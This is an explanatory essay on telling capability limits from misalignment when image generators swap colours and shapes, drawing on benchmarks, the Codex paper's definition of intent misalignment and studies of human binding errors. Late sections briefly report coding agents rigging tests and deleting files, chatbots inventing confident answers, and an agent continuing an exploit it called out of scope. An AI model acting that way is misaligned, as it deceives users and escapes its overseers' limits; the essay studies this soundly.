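# Telling capability limits from misalignment when AI models fail at compositional instructions

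## One wrong picture and its possible causes

A text-to-image model turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Suppose a user asks for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the model draws a blue cube and a red sphere. The picture has the requested shapes and colors, but pairs them wrongly. This prompt is a compositional instruction because it specifies both the parts of the picture and how they must be combined. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) connect the ability to follow such instructions to control, because users can steer a model better if it can draw either a brown dog with a black cat or a black dog with a brown cat, whichever they request.

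Mix-ups of this kind are well known. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tested models on a hundred prompts that each ask for two objects in two different colours, and the best model got 35% of them right. Models sometimes swap the two objects' colours or let a colour leak onto the background. Simple prompts of this sort are now nearly solved, and *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 86% on the same task. Models still fail most prompts that combine many requirements. No model that Kamath and colleagues tested got more than 35.8% of their longer prompts entirely right, and the best dedicated image model reached 23.9% on the hardest prompts that Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) could devise for *GenOlympiad*. Models are also still better at producing the separate parts of a prompt than at combining them correctly. *UniSpark*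 (2026), a recent open model, scores 0.93 out of 1 for drawing two objects and 0.73 for giving each its own colour.

The wrong picture does not show what went wrong. At least four explanations fit a failing mark:

- The model cannot hold the pairing. Somewhere along the way it loses track of which colour goes with which shape.
- The model holds the pairing, but its output does not use it.
- The model can do the task, but its training pushed it towards something else, such as attractive pictures.
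- The picture was right, and the judge, meaning the person or model that scored it, misread it.

More than one of these can be true at once.

### From prompt to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. One component turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The generator then starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, using those numbers at each step to steer towards a picture that fits the words. The term "vision-language model" usually refers to a model that takes in a picture and a question and returns text. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for both kinds of model, because both can have trouble with binding, which means keeping track of which features belong to which object. A model that reuses one code for "green" and one for "triangle" across a whole scene can mix up which features go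 together. Given a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, it may make a binding error and report a yellow X that is not there.

Between input and output, such a model holds everything as lists of numbers, called internal representations. If those numbers never encode that red goes with the cube, no later step can recover the pairing, though a model that used each colour once would still get the running example right half the time by luck. Researchers test for the pairing with a probe, a small separate program trained to predict some fact about the scene from the numbers alone. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applied probes to DINOv2-Large, a model that turns pictures into representations. The probes could predict which features belonged together, even in scenes whose exact make-up was not in their training data. Probes that used nothing more complex than products of pairs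 of numbers did almost as well as a neural network with three million parameters, so the pairing was not very hard to extract.

DINOv2-Large takes in pictures but does not draw them, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the output depends on it. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) tested this dependence by cutting connections inside a generator that receives a reference picture along with the prompt. Colour and style travelled from the reference into the representations of the prompt's words, and from there into the new picture. A person's identity passed directly from the reference to the new picture. If different kinds of information take different routes, a generator could have a readout failure, in which it encodes a pairing in one place but still draws the wrong scene because the pairing never reaches the output.

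### What training teaches

Developers usually train a generator in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they show it huge numbers of pictures with captions and adjust its weights, the internal settings that fix how it responds, until it can reconstruct pictures from their captions. Chen and colleagues point out that this method has a weakness, because the generator learns what words mean for pictures only through the captions. If a caption leaves unclear which object is red, the generator learns little from it about which colour belongs to which object, and if the caption omits the colour, it learns nothing about that.

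As a possible remedy, researchers retrained Qwen-Image, an open image generator, on captions laid out as records, with a separate entry for each object and its properties. They retrained a second copy on ordinary prose captions, using the same pictures and training budget. In both systems, a language model expanded the user's request into the format of the training captions. On GenEval 2, whose prompts combine up to ten requirements, the record-trained system scored 72.5 and the prose-trained one 56.2. So at least part of the problem came from what the model had learned from its captions. The records also held more detail than the prose, so their layout may not explain the whole difference.

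The survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that pretraining aims at likelihood or faithful reconstruction, which is not quite what users want. Developers therefore add a second stage, preference fine-tuning, which trains the model further to make outputs that a judge prefers more likely. In the standard recipe, people rank several outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict the rankings, then adjust the generator so that its pictures score higher with the reward model. Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on pairs of better and worse pictures. A penalty keeps the generator from drifting far from the pretrained model.

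The result then depends on what the judge scores. *ReNO* (2024) notes that one scorer, the LAION aesthetic predictor, does not take the prompt as input. Developers can use it as a training objective, but it gives a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere the same score whatever the user asked for. Human preferences do take the prompt into account, but Ghosh and colleagues observe that models of human preference combine beauty, realism and fit to the prompt into one score, so an attractive picture that doesn't match the prompt can outscore a plainer one that does.

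It is less clear how often favoring looks makes a model follow the prompt less closely. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored 18 image models separately on looks and on fit to the prompt, and the two scores were closely correlated. GPT Image 2, at the top, scored 9.19 and 8.96 out of 10, while GLM Image, at the bottom, scored 2.31 and 2.69. This is evidence against a general trade-off, although comparing different companies' products cannot show how extra training on looks would affect any one of them. Hu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing web-page code, satisfied more of their hard prompts than any dedicated image model but produced less pleasing pictures.

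### Who marks the picture

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the results. Human judgment is the standard, but hiring people to score every run costs too much. On arena websites, users pick the better of two pictures, and their votes rank the models but don't show what went wrong in a picture. Most benchmarks therefore use other models as judges.

In GenEval, one program finds and outlines each object and greys out the background. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a phrase, then picks the colour name that best fits the cut-out. In 2023, GenEval's verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The method made mistakes on objects with holes, overlapping objects and clip art, and it is less accurate on pictures from newer generators. Kamath and colleagues show a correctly placed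 toothbrush that the detector labelled a bird, probably because its training photographs showed toothbrushes in bathrooms and hands, and birds in the sky. Across the benchmark, the automatic score was within about three points of human judgement for the oldest generators they checked, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) still reports GenEval scores, but only for continuity with older work.

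Many newer benchmarks instead use a vision-language model as the judge, asking it questions about the picture. The judge can make binding errors too, so it may be wrong about whether the generator made one. To check whether a picture contains eight blue caps, Hu and colleagues have their judge draw a box around each cap and answer one small question per box, and ordinary code does the counting. They do this because the judge is often wrong when asked the whole question at once. When the judge cannot place the boxes reliably, they drop the item.

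### What hangs on the cause

The right fix depends on the cause. If the judge misread a correct picture, the model needs no repair, and fine-tuning it against that judge would train it away from correct pictures. If training rewarded attractive pictures over accurate ones, the reward has to change. If the model was able to draw the right scene, a better prompt or a second try may be enough. But if it cannot match attributes to the right objects, more tries will succeed only by luck, and its training data or design has to change.

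He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEMS*, improved the results of two image generators without changing their weights. A multimodal language model split each prompt into yes-or-no requirements, checked the picture against them and rewrote the prompt, for up to five rounds. On GenEval 2, Z-Image-Turbo rose from 31.0 to 63.5 and Qwen-Image-2512 from 29.0 to 70.4, so the generators could already produce many of the correct pictures. Some of the gain came from chance, since a plain random search raised Z-Image-Turbo to 43.5. Still, Qwen-Image-2512's 70.4 is close to the 72.5 that Chen and colleagues got by retraining a sister version of that model. Because such different methods led to similar scores, an evaluator who saw only the scores could not tell which fault the model originally had.

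Rewriting a prompt helps most when a language model can do the missing step. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote Hu and colleagues' prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, success on prompts that require an unstated calculation, such as a request for 23 dice that add up to 131, rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. Success on prompts about perspective and three-dimensional layout fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

The possible causes should also have different effects as scenes grow. A model that loses pairings should suffer from interference, the confusion that arises when it represents several objects at once using shared features, and each added object creates more chances for a mix-up. In the human ratings that Kamath and colleagues collected, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of single requirements right. If success on each requirement were independent of the others, the model would get everything right in 60% of prompts with three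 requirements and 18% of prompts with ten. The actual rates were 58% and 4%. Interference would produce such a shortfall at ten, but longer prompts may also contain a larger share of counts and spatial relations, which are harder, so these results don't establish that interference is the cause.

*SANEval* (2026) groups colour scores by the number of objects in the prompt. GPT Image 1 scores 0.62 with one object, 0.59 with two and 0.45 with more than ten. A capacity limit would explain the decline but not the 0.62, because a prompt with one object has no second object to swap colours with. Something else, perhaps the judge, is already lowering the score. Judge errors can grow as models improve, which is how GenEval came to underrate the newer generators.

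AI safety researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. If a model cannot match the color red to the cube, its failure does not show that it has such an aim. But if it could have drawn the right scene and could tell that the user wanted it, yet drew something else, that is an intent-following failure. Someone who mistakes this for a capability limit will wait for a bigger model, and a bigger model with the same reward may only get better at scoring well on that reward.

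## What it means to be able, and what it means to follow intent

An evaluator who calls the blue cube and red sphere an intent-following failure has to show that the model could have drawn the right picture and could tell that the user wanted it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) based a working definition on these two requirements in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, an OpenAI language model that writes computer programs. In an appendix on alignment, they looked for problems that would persist or get worse as such models became more capable.

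Informal definitions of alignment turn on what a model intends. Whether a model like Codex intends anything is unclear, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues replaced intention with conditions that an experimenter can check. On their definition, a model is "intent misaligned" if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and both of these hold:

- The model is capable of outputting A (the ability clause).
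- The model is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B (the recognition clause).

A model can be "capable" of a task even if the capability is latent. One way to establish this is to get the model to do the task, using a better prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, changes to its internals, or another technique that draws on what the model already has without adding anything new. An indirect way is to show that the model can do another task that is impossible without doing this one.

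Success by either route shows that a model has an ability, but failure by both doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because an untried prompt might work. An evaluator can therefore show that a model is misaligned in this sense but can never fully rule it out.

### The buggy-code experiment

Codex learned to write programs by predicting code that programmers had shared on GitHub. That training favours continuing a file the way it began. Chen, Tworek and colleagues therefore expected the model to follow bad code with more bad code, even when it could write better code.

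They tested this on 158 programming problems, each with a written description and a set of automatic tests. For 30 of the problems they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count, that let the code run without an error but give a wrong answer. Codex models of several sizes then attempted every problem under three conditions: after three worked examples with correct code, after three with buggy code, and with no examples. Some prompts added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

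The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The instruction helped only a little. Even with no examples, the models did significantly worse than they were capable of.

The results after correct examples support the ability clause, since they show the same model writing better code. There is less evidence for the recognition clause. Chen, Tworek and colleagues assumed that a little fine-tuning would make the model detect the instruction, but did not test this. They also considered whether buggy examples confuse the model so that it can no longer write good code. They thought this unlikely, because GitHub is full of code with such bugs and the model must have seen plenty of it. Their argument is reasonable, but the verdict still depends partly on plausibility.

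The result is dated, because the models had at most 12 billion parameters and had not undergone preference fine-tuning, which the paper mentions only as a future remedy. Testing the same model on the same problem in two contexts is still useful, because the better result can be treated as a lower bound on what the model can do. The paper also reports that Codex had difficulty keeping track of which operation applied to which variable. This binding problem in code looks much more like a capability limit.

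### Applying the definition to the cube and the sphere

In the running example, A is the picture with the red cube and B is the picture with the colours swapped. Different findings would support different conclusions.

| What the evaluator finds | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|
| People look at the picture and see a red cube and a blue sphere | No failure; the judge misread the picture |
| No prompt, procedure or light fine-tuning gets the pairing right more often than chance | Capability limit, until someone finds a method that works |
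| A reworded prompt works, but nothing shows that the model got the pairing from the original words | The model can draw the scene but may not have understood the request |
| A probe recovers the pairing from the internals, but no method gets it into the picture | Readout failure |
| The model can draw the scene and got the pairing from the original words, yet it draws the swapped scene | Intent-following failure |

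The third row is easy to mistake for the last. Suppose the model fails on "a red cube and a blue sphere" but succeeds on "There are two objects. The cube is red. The sphere is blue." The ability clause holds because the model has drawn the scene. But the recognition clause may not hold, because the longer wording could supply a pairing of colors and shapes that the model couldn't extract from the shorter one. To find out whether the model had extracted the pairing, an evaluator could run a probe on the numbers it computes from the original prompt before drawing starts.

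Readout failures show a weakness in the indirect route to capability. Suppose a model that handles both text and pictures answers "red" when asked what colour the cube should be, then draws a blue one. The answer suggests that the model can keep track of which colour goes with the cube, because answering seems to require it. But drawing the pairing is a different task, and the definition requires that the model be able to *output* A. It is also hard to tell from outside whether one task requires another. The model might have answered "red" because that word stood next to "cube" in the prompt, without forming a representation that could guide a picture.

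When comparing pictures, an evaluator should consider everything the user cares about. If the reworded prompt produces the right colours in a blurred and cluttered picture, the model has shown that it can do better on colour, but not that it can produce a picture the user would prefer overall. Chen, Tworek and colleagues could largely ignore this problem because users nearly always prefer working code to broken code.

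### Competence, performance and coincidence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Prompts and sampling settings can similarly make a model fail at a task it is able to do, which is why *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) does not base a diagnosis on a single failed test item. The item's wording may have been ambiguous, the output may have varied by chance, or the scoring program may have misread the answer. The paper defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items.

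A simple account of ability follows from this, but it is too lenient: a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. The ability clause comes close to that account and has the same flaw. Suppose a generator paints every cube red and every sphere blue because most cubes and spheres in its training pictures had those colours. It would pass the running example every time, under any wording, but a request for a blue cube would show that it cannot bind colours to shapes.

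The conditional analysis of ability, a philosophical view that goes back to the early twentieth century, holds roughly that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Applying this to models requires a stand-in for trying. One candidate is to check that the output changes when the request changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. For the cube and sphere, swapping the two colour words should change the picture, and replacing "and" with "next to" should leave the colours alone. The evaluator then judges ability only from the outputs that pass these checks.

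The generator that always paints cubes red fails the first check, so its successes are not evidence that it can bind colours to objects, nor do its failures on blue cubes show that it tried and fell short. The check helps separate causes, because a model that responds to the task and still gets it wrong looks limited, while one that responds to something else has not yet shown what it can do. However, an evaluator may have to discard most of the trials and judge from the few that remain. The checks also test only behaviour, so they cannot distinguish two abilities that would produce the same output in every case.

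### One success in a hundred

Suppose a model is asked for a red cube and a blue sphere, and gets the colours right in 1 picture out of 100. Random pairing would get them right half the time, so something is steering the model to the wrong answer. Asking for a blue cube and a red sphere helps to show the cause. If the model still draws a blue cube, it probably tends to draw blue cubes regardless of the request. If it swaps the colours again and draws a red cube, its output depends on the requested pairing, so it must have information about which colour goes with which shape, even though it appears not to.

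In a larger scene, the same score of 1 in 100 is about what luck would produce. There are 120 ways to match five colours to five objects, so random pairing succeeds about once in 120 pictures. A single success in 100 tries is also weak evidence about the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%.

Any definition of capability therefore needs a baseline. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance over many questions and prompts to be significantly above a baseline and to survive minor rewording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds on the probability of success. Below the lower one the task is practically impossible for the model, and above the higher one the model solves it reliably, which excludes lucky guesses. Between the two, success is unstable. A rate of 1 in 100 will usually fall there, though the evaluator chooses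 the thresholds.

Rare success is stronger evidence of ability when random guessing would almost never work. For one example problem in the Codex paper, the model has a 0.5% chance of producing a correct solution per attempt. Random typing would almost never pass the tests, so the model has part of what the problem requires, and it has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Someone must then pick out the correct attempt. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems on a single try. With 100 tries per problem, it solved 77.5% when Chen, Tworek and colleagues used the tests to choose an attempt, but 44.5% when they chose the one in which the model was most confident. A user without the tests would see much less ability than the 77.5% figure suggests.

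### Success with help

If a model succeeds only when someone leads it through the steps, what we can conclude about its ability depends on what the help contained. The instruction "Draw the objects one at a time" doesn't specify which colour goes with which object. If that instruction is enough, the model must have worked out the pairing from the original request, so the capability was latent. A layout sketch with a red box marked "cube" supplies the pairing, so success shows that the model can follow a sketch, but not that it can work out the pairing itself.

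*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to measure this in models that take both text and pictures. It breaks a task into prerequisite steps and defines capability as the probability of success when the evaluator fixes the state of those steps:

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

Here X is the task, X = 1 means success, and "do" means the evaluator sets the prerequisites A to the state a instead of just observing them. The evaluator measures the model's "natural" capability by leaving the prerequisites alone, its "intrinsic" capability by supplying correct ones, and its "resilience" by supplying false ones.

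Suppose the prerequisite for drawing a scene is a list of which object has which colour. If a model scores 40% without the list and 95% with a correct one, it can do the drawing step and the fault lies earlier. Giving it a list with the colours reversed shows whether it understood the pairing at all without the list. If its score collapses, it was copying the list. If it still draws the requested red cube in many pictures, it was also using the original request.

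### How little fine-tuning still counts

Fine-tuning is the hardest case, because it can reveal an ability or create one. The Codex definition accepts fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used. This is a loose standard, since even a small fraction of that amount may be enough to teach colour binding from scratch. *The Master Key Hypothesis* is stricter, counting a capability as latent if prompting or steering the model's internals can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training. An image generator that pairs colours correctly only after fine-tuning on fifty examples would have a latent capability under the Codex definition but not under the stricter one.

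The type of training also does not settle whether a model already had an ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the important distinction is whether training makes behaviour already within the model's reach more likely or extends that reach. Training on demonstrations can extend it if the demonstrations are good enough, and reinforcement learning may only make reachable behaviour more likely if a strong penalty keeps the model close to where it started.

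Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to count how much information fine-tuning adds. Before the model trains on each example, they record how badly it predicts the answer. The cost is measured in bits: an answer to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and an answer it was sure of costs nothing. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

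EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Each ℓ is the model's loss on one training answer just before it learned from that answer, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new ones. The sum of the ℓ values minus nL is the excess description length (EDL), the amount of generally useful information the model learned.

An invented example shows how this separates the cases. In each training item, the model must say whether the cube in a request is red or blue. A model that guesses has a loss of one bit per answer. If it becomes almost perfect after ten items, its EDL is about 10 bits, however many more items follow. If it improves evenly over 10,000 items, its EDL is about 5,000 bits. Both models began by guessing and ended nearly perfect, so testing them before and after training would not distinguish them. The first model needed so little information from training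 that it must already have had most of what the task requires. If the training answers are random, the EDL is near zero because they contain nothing that carries over to new examples.

Donoway and colleagues develop the measure through theorems and toy models. It gives a number of bits, which depends on the training method, and someone still has to decide how many bits are too many. They point out that the number matters in practice because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with little data and computing power.

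The Codex paper contains a cruder check, though its purpose was different. Codex is a GPT model fine-tuned on 100 billion tokens, or word pieces, of code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues were surprised to find that starting with a pretrained language model sped up training but did not improve the results. If a model without the pretraining does just as well after the same training, the training data were enough to teach the ability, so success afterwards is weak evidence that it was latent in the pretrained model. A dataset that helps a pretrained image generator but not an untrained copy would be much better evidence of latent capability.

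### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

All these tests try to separate what a model can do from what it is aiming at. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two. They were writing about how a machine might infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but the mathematics applies to anything that acts.

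An agent can be modeled as a reward and a planner. The reward R scores each possible action in each situation. The planner p turns the reward into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. A generator that has the goal of complying but cannot bind has a good reward and a poor planner. If it can bind but aims at something else, the planner is good and the reward is wrong.

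The theorem is that for any policy and any reward whatever, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward and always return that policy. Perfect knowledge of the behaviour therefore rules out no reward at all. Three explanations fit every policy, including that of the generator with the blue cube:

- The agent has no preferences and follows its policy by rote.
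- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and does it perfectly.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always picks the worst action by its own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these silly ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the simplest planner that fits the behaviour to its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations above. Each of them is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing a reasonable explanation also adds almost no length. An agent that skilfully pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that pursues the opposite goal and gets everything backwards, and the two descriptions differ only by a pair of minus signs.

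They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is *more* complex than the silly ones, because it has to include detailed information about biases. This is the weakest part of their case. A complex explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complex behaviour. The argument might also count against using simplicity in physics, which few people would accept, since a "law of physics" that merely lists everything that ever happens would fit the evidence as well as the real laws do. But even if this objection is right, simplicity still doesn't favour the original explanation over the reversed one, because the two are about the same length however complex the original is.

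The usual reply is that evaluators have evidence beyond behaviour. This is right when they can examine the model's internals, but trying more prompts adds nothing, because the theorem already assumes full knowledge of how the agent responds to everything. Suppose two generators produce identical pictures for every prompt, but one never forms the correct pairing, while the other forms it and then reverses it at a late stage. No prompt could tell them apart, but disabling the late stage would correct the second one's pictures.

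Training history also provides evidence. If developers rewarded pictures using a scorer that doesn't take the prompt as input, the model is more likely to be producing whatever scores well. If the training captions never said which object had which colour, a capability limit is more likely. Neither fact is decisive, since a model may not learn what its developers rewarded. Looking inside the network is also difficult because its parts aren't labelled as goals or skills, so researchers need some idea of what a goal looks like before they can find one.

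Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The Codex definition also depends on such assumptions. It uses the user's preference, which the user can state, so nobody has to guess the model's reward. But someone still has to judge which techniques reveal an ability and which add it, and that can't be determined from the model's behaviour.

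### How widely to use the word "misalignment"

Some writers would call much of what looks like incompetence misalignment. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, describes a hypothetical military drone that shoots a child. The drone may have aimed badly, or it may have learned from its training data to shoot anyone in a hat. In the second case, better aim would make it more dangerous. The essay also counts chatbots' invented facts as misalignment, because a model can write "I don't know" but training rewards a confident guess instead.

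The Codex definition counts invented facts as misalignment if the model can also tell that it is unsure and that the user would want to know. The essay's programming examples are more mixed. It attributes deleted files and rigged tests to training that rewarded passing tests, but it also allows that a coding model may not understand that the user wants the files kept. If so, the model does not meet the definition's recognition clause, and the deletion is a capability limit.

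Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to inferring misalignment from results. We can't observe intentions directly, so unless someone states them beforehand, almost any bad outcome can later be called "unintended". Results can also mislead because an aligned system can cause harm by accident, while a misaligned one may cause none. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance and judging the system against it. A compositional instruction such as "a red cube and a blue sphere" does this unusually well because it specifies the objects and their colors before the model draws anything. A request for "something cheerful for the office" leaves far more room to decide afterward what was intended.

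Even when the intended output is clear, the model may be unable to produce it. Großmann notes that recent definitions from OpenAI and the evaluator METR count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it does harm. Taken literally, "unintended" would cover every swapped colour, even from a model that cannot bind colours to objects. The requirement that a model recognise its behaviour as unintended is sometimes easy to meet for agents that write out their reasoning. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then proposed to continue. Image generators seldom leave such evidence.

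Others want to reserve the word "misalignment" for systems that pursue their own aims. A commenter on the Thing of Things essay argues that alignment was worth studying because it named a new kind of risk, a machine that acts as if it were actively hostile, and that most of the essay's examples show the ordinary difficulty of making software work. This distinction has some merit, because a system that seeks power or resists correction calls for precautions that a colour swap doesn't. Using one word for both also makes it easier to exaggerate the small problem or dismiss the large one.

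Under the narrow usage, we would have to ignore failures like the one in Codex until we had evidence of an aim, even though the gap between what the model could do and what it did grew with scale. "Intent-following failure" is a more modest term for such cases, because it could apply to Codex without assuming that the model wanted to write buggy code, or that it had aims at all.

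## Binding errors in human perception, and how they are told from guesses

People who glimpse several coloured shapes at once sometimes report the right colours on the wrong shapes, like the model that draws a blue cube and a red sphere. With people, there is little doubt that they are trying to answer correctly, because they have agreed to take part, understand the question and gain nothing by answering wrongly. Psychologists have studied these errors since the 1970s but still disagree about how many are binding errors and how many are guesses or other mistakes.

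### Features first, objects later

When we look at a scene we seem to see whole objects immediately. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, argued that this impression comes at the end of a series of steps that we don't notice. They call colour and orientation "dimensions", and call red and vertical "features", meaning particular values on a dimension. In their theory, perception goes like this:

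1. The visual system registers features automatically and across the whole scene at once, handling each dimension separately. At this stage it has registered red, blue, a cube shape and a round shape, but not which goes with which.
2. Attention moves to one location at a time.
3. The features present at that location become parts of a single object.
4. The object normally stays together in memory, but its features can come apart again as the memory fades or other objects interfere with it.

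Nobody sees a shape with no colour, so features outside attention must also combine before a person becomes aware of them. Treisman and Gelade proposed that they combine according to expectation or at random. Expectation usually keeps us from seeing a blue sun in a yellow sky, but it doesn't help with a cube and a sphere that could each be any colour.

If registering orange doesn't require attention to its location, a person should be able to know that something orange is present without knowing where it is. But they shouldn't be able to identify a pink X among blue X's and pink O's without finding it. Treisman and Gelade briefly showed six people twelve coloured letters and asked which of two targets was there and where. When people placed the target far from its true position, they still named it correctly about 68% of the time if it was defined by a single feature, but only 50% of the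 time, the rate expected from guessing, if it was defined by a combination of colour and shape.

### Searching for one feature or for a combination

Treisman and Gelade's best-known evidence comes from timing people as they search. In a feature search, a single property identifies the target. In a conjunction search, the target shares each of its properties with some of the other items, and only the combination is unique. Six people searched cards with up to 30 letters. They looked for any blue letter or any S in the feature search, and for a green T among green X's and brown T's in the conjunction search.

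When the target was present, each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the conjunction search and only 3.1 to the feature search. The fitted lines give about 1.26 seconds to find the green T among 30 letters, against 0.54 seconds for the single-feature targets. When the green T was absent, each extra letter added 67.1 milliseconds, roughly twice as much as when it was present. We would expect this if people checked the letters one by one and stopped at the target, since they would find it halfway through on average.

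With one letter on the card, the conjunction search was no slower than the feature search, so checking two properties was not hard in itself. The difficulty arose when there were other letters whose features could get mixed up with the target's. General difficulty doesn't explain the pattern either, because finding a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones could take as long as three seconds, yet the time did not rise by a steady amount per item. Practice didn't remove the effect. Two people who completed 1,664 trials of the conjunction search stopped improving about halfway through, with no sign that they had developed a special detector for "green T".

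Search times are still indirect evidence about binding, because a fast search doesn't prove that someone has bound the features. Treisman, in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, reports that later experiments found much faster conjunction searches when the features were very easy to tell apart, particularly for colour and size. Treisman's explanation is that people can ignore a whole group of items, such as everything moving sideways, and then look for the only green thing in the rest, which requires no joining of features. Schneegans and Bays (2018), in *New perspectives on binding in visual working memory*, also note that later research challenged the simple division into fast feature searches and slow conjunction searches.

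### Illusory conjunctions

The errors themselves are more direct evidence. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt described them in 1982 in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* and called them illusory conjunctions. Their example is a red rose with green leaves in a grey vase. Someone who saw a green rose, a red vase and grey leaves would have seen the right colours but matched each one to the wrong object.

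To produce these errors, the experimenters had to stop people from attending to each item in turn. They showed a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end for about a fifth of a second, and people had to report the digits before the letters and their colours. Grabowecky (1987), in a thesis from Treisman's laboratory, explains that the digits spread attention across the whole row, and that the analysis included only trials on which people got the digits right. According to Treisman, people reported illusory conjunctions on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they reported correct combinations.

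Some of those reports could have been guesses, so Treisman and Schmidt compared two kinds of wrong answer. Suppose the card shows a green X and a red O. Answering "red X" is a conjunction error, because it wrongly combines two features that were on the card. Answering "yellow X" is an intrusion, because nothing on the card was yellow. Conjunction errors were significantly more common than intrusions, and people who were inventing colours would have no reason to favour the ones on the card.

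Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes a version in which people only had to say whether a target, such as a red N, was present. They said yes to 68% of cards with the target, 35% of cards with a green N and a red X, and 22% of cards with a green N and nothing red. The 22% is the rate of errors from misperceiving a feature or guessing. The additional 13 percentage points for cards with a red X suggest that people sometimes combined the red of the X with the N.

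Prinzmetal tested whether people *see* these combinations. Twelve people looked at two rows of circles for an average of 80 milliseconds and said whether any circle contained a plus sign. When one circle held a vertical line and another a horizontal line, they wrongly reported a plus 18.5% of the time, compared with 6% when both lines had the same orientation. They also reported false pluses more often when the two lines were in the same row (22%) than in different rows (15%), although the distance between the lines was the same.

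If people had merely noticed a vertical and a horizontal line and inferred a plus, the rows should not have affected their answers. Five of the twelve participants also volunteered that they had sometimes seen more than one plus or more than two lines, although Prinzmetal had told them that neither ever happened.

### A limit of processing, not of will

The people in these experiments could do the task when they had longer to look. In Treisman and Gelade's experiment with the twelve letters, people needed to see the card for 414 milliseconds to identify 80% of the conjunction targets, but for only 65 milliseconds to identify 80% of the single-feature ones. A second group saw both kinds of target for the same time, 117 milliseconds on average. They identified 92% of the single-feature targets and 59% of the conjunction targets, where guessing would give 50%. They had no less reason to try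 on the conjunction trials, but those trials required them to join features, and they didn't have enough time to do that.

It is less certain that they lacked *attention*. Navon and Ehrlich (1995) point out in *Illusory conjunctions* that Treisman and Schmidt found more conjunction errors than feature errors only when they loaded people's attention. But the loaded and unloaded conditions also differed in how long people saw the display, how sure they were of where to look and how soon they reported. This is a problem for feature integration theory. It matters less for whether people were unable or unwilling to answer correctly, because having too little time or being unsure of the location is also a processing limit. Injury can impose a similar limit. Ro, Pierce and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates of Visual Feature Binding*, cite studies in which illusory conjunctions were more common in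 patients with attention problems after damage to the parietal lobe, an area towards the top and back of the brain.

Judging number at a glance shows the same contrast. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons threw beans towards a box and estimated, without counting, how many had landed inside. He was always right with three or four beans and began to make mistakes at five. Psychologists call this fast, accurate judgement of small numbers subitizing. Beyond about four items, people either estimate, with growing error, or count, which takes noticeably longer for each additional item. Campbell and colleagues link this limit to interference between the items. Jevons's mistakes reflect a limit on what he could judge at a glance, not a weaker wish to be right about larger numbers, and with time to count he could have got nine beans right too.

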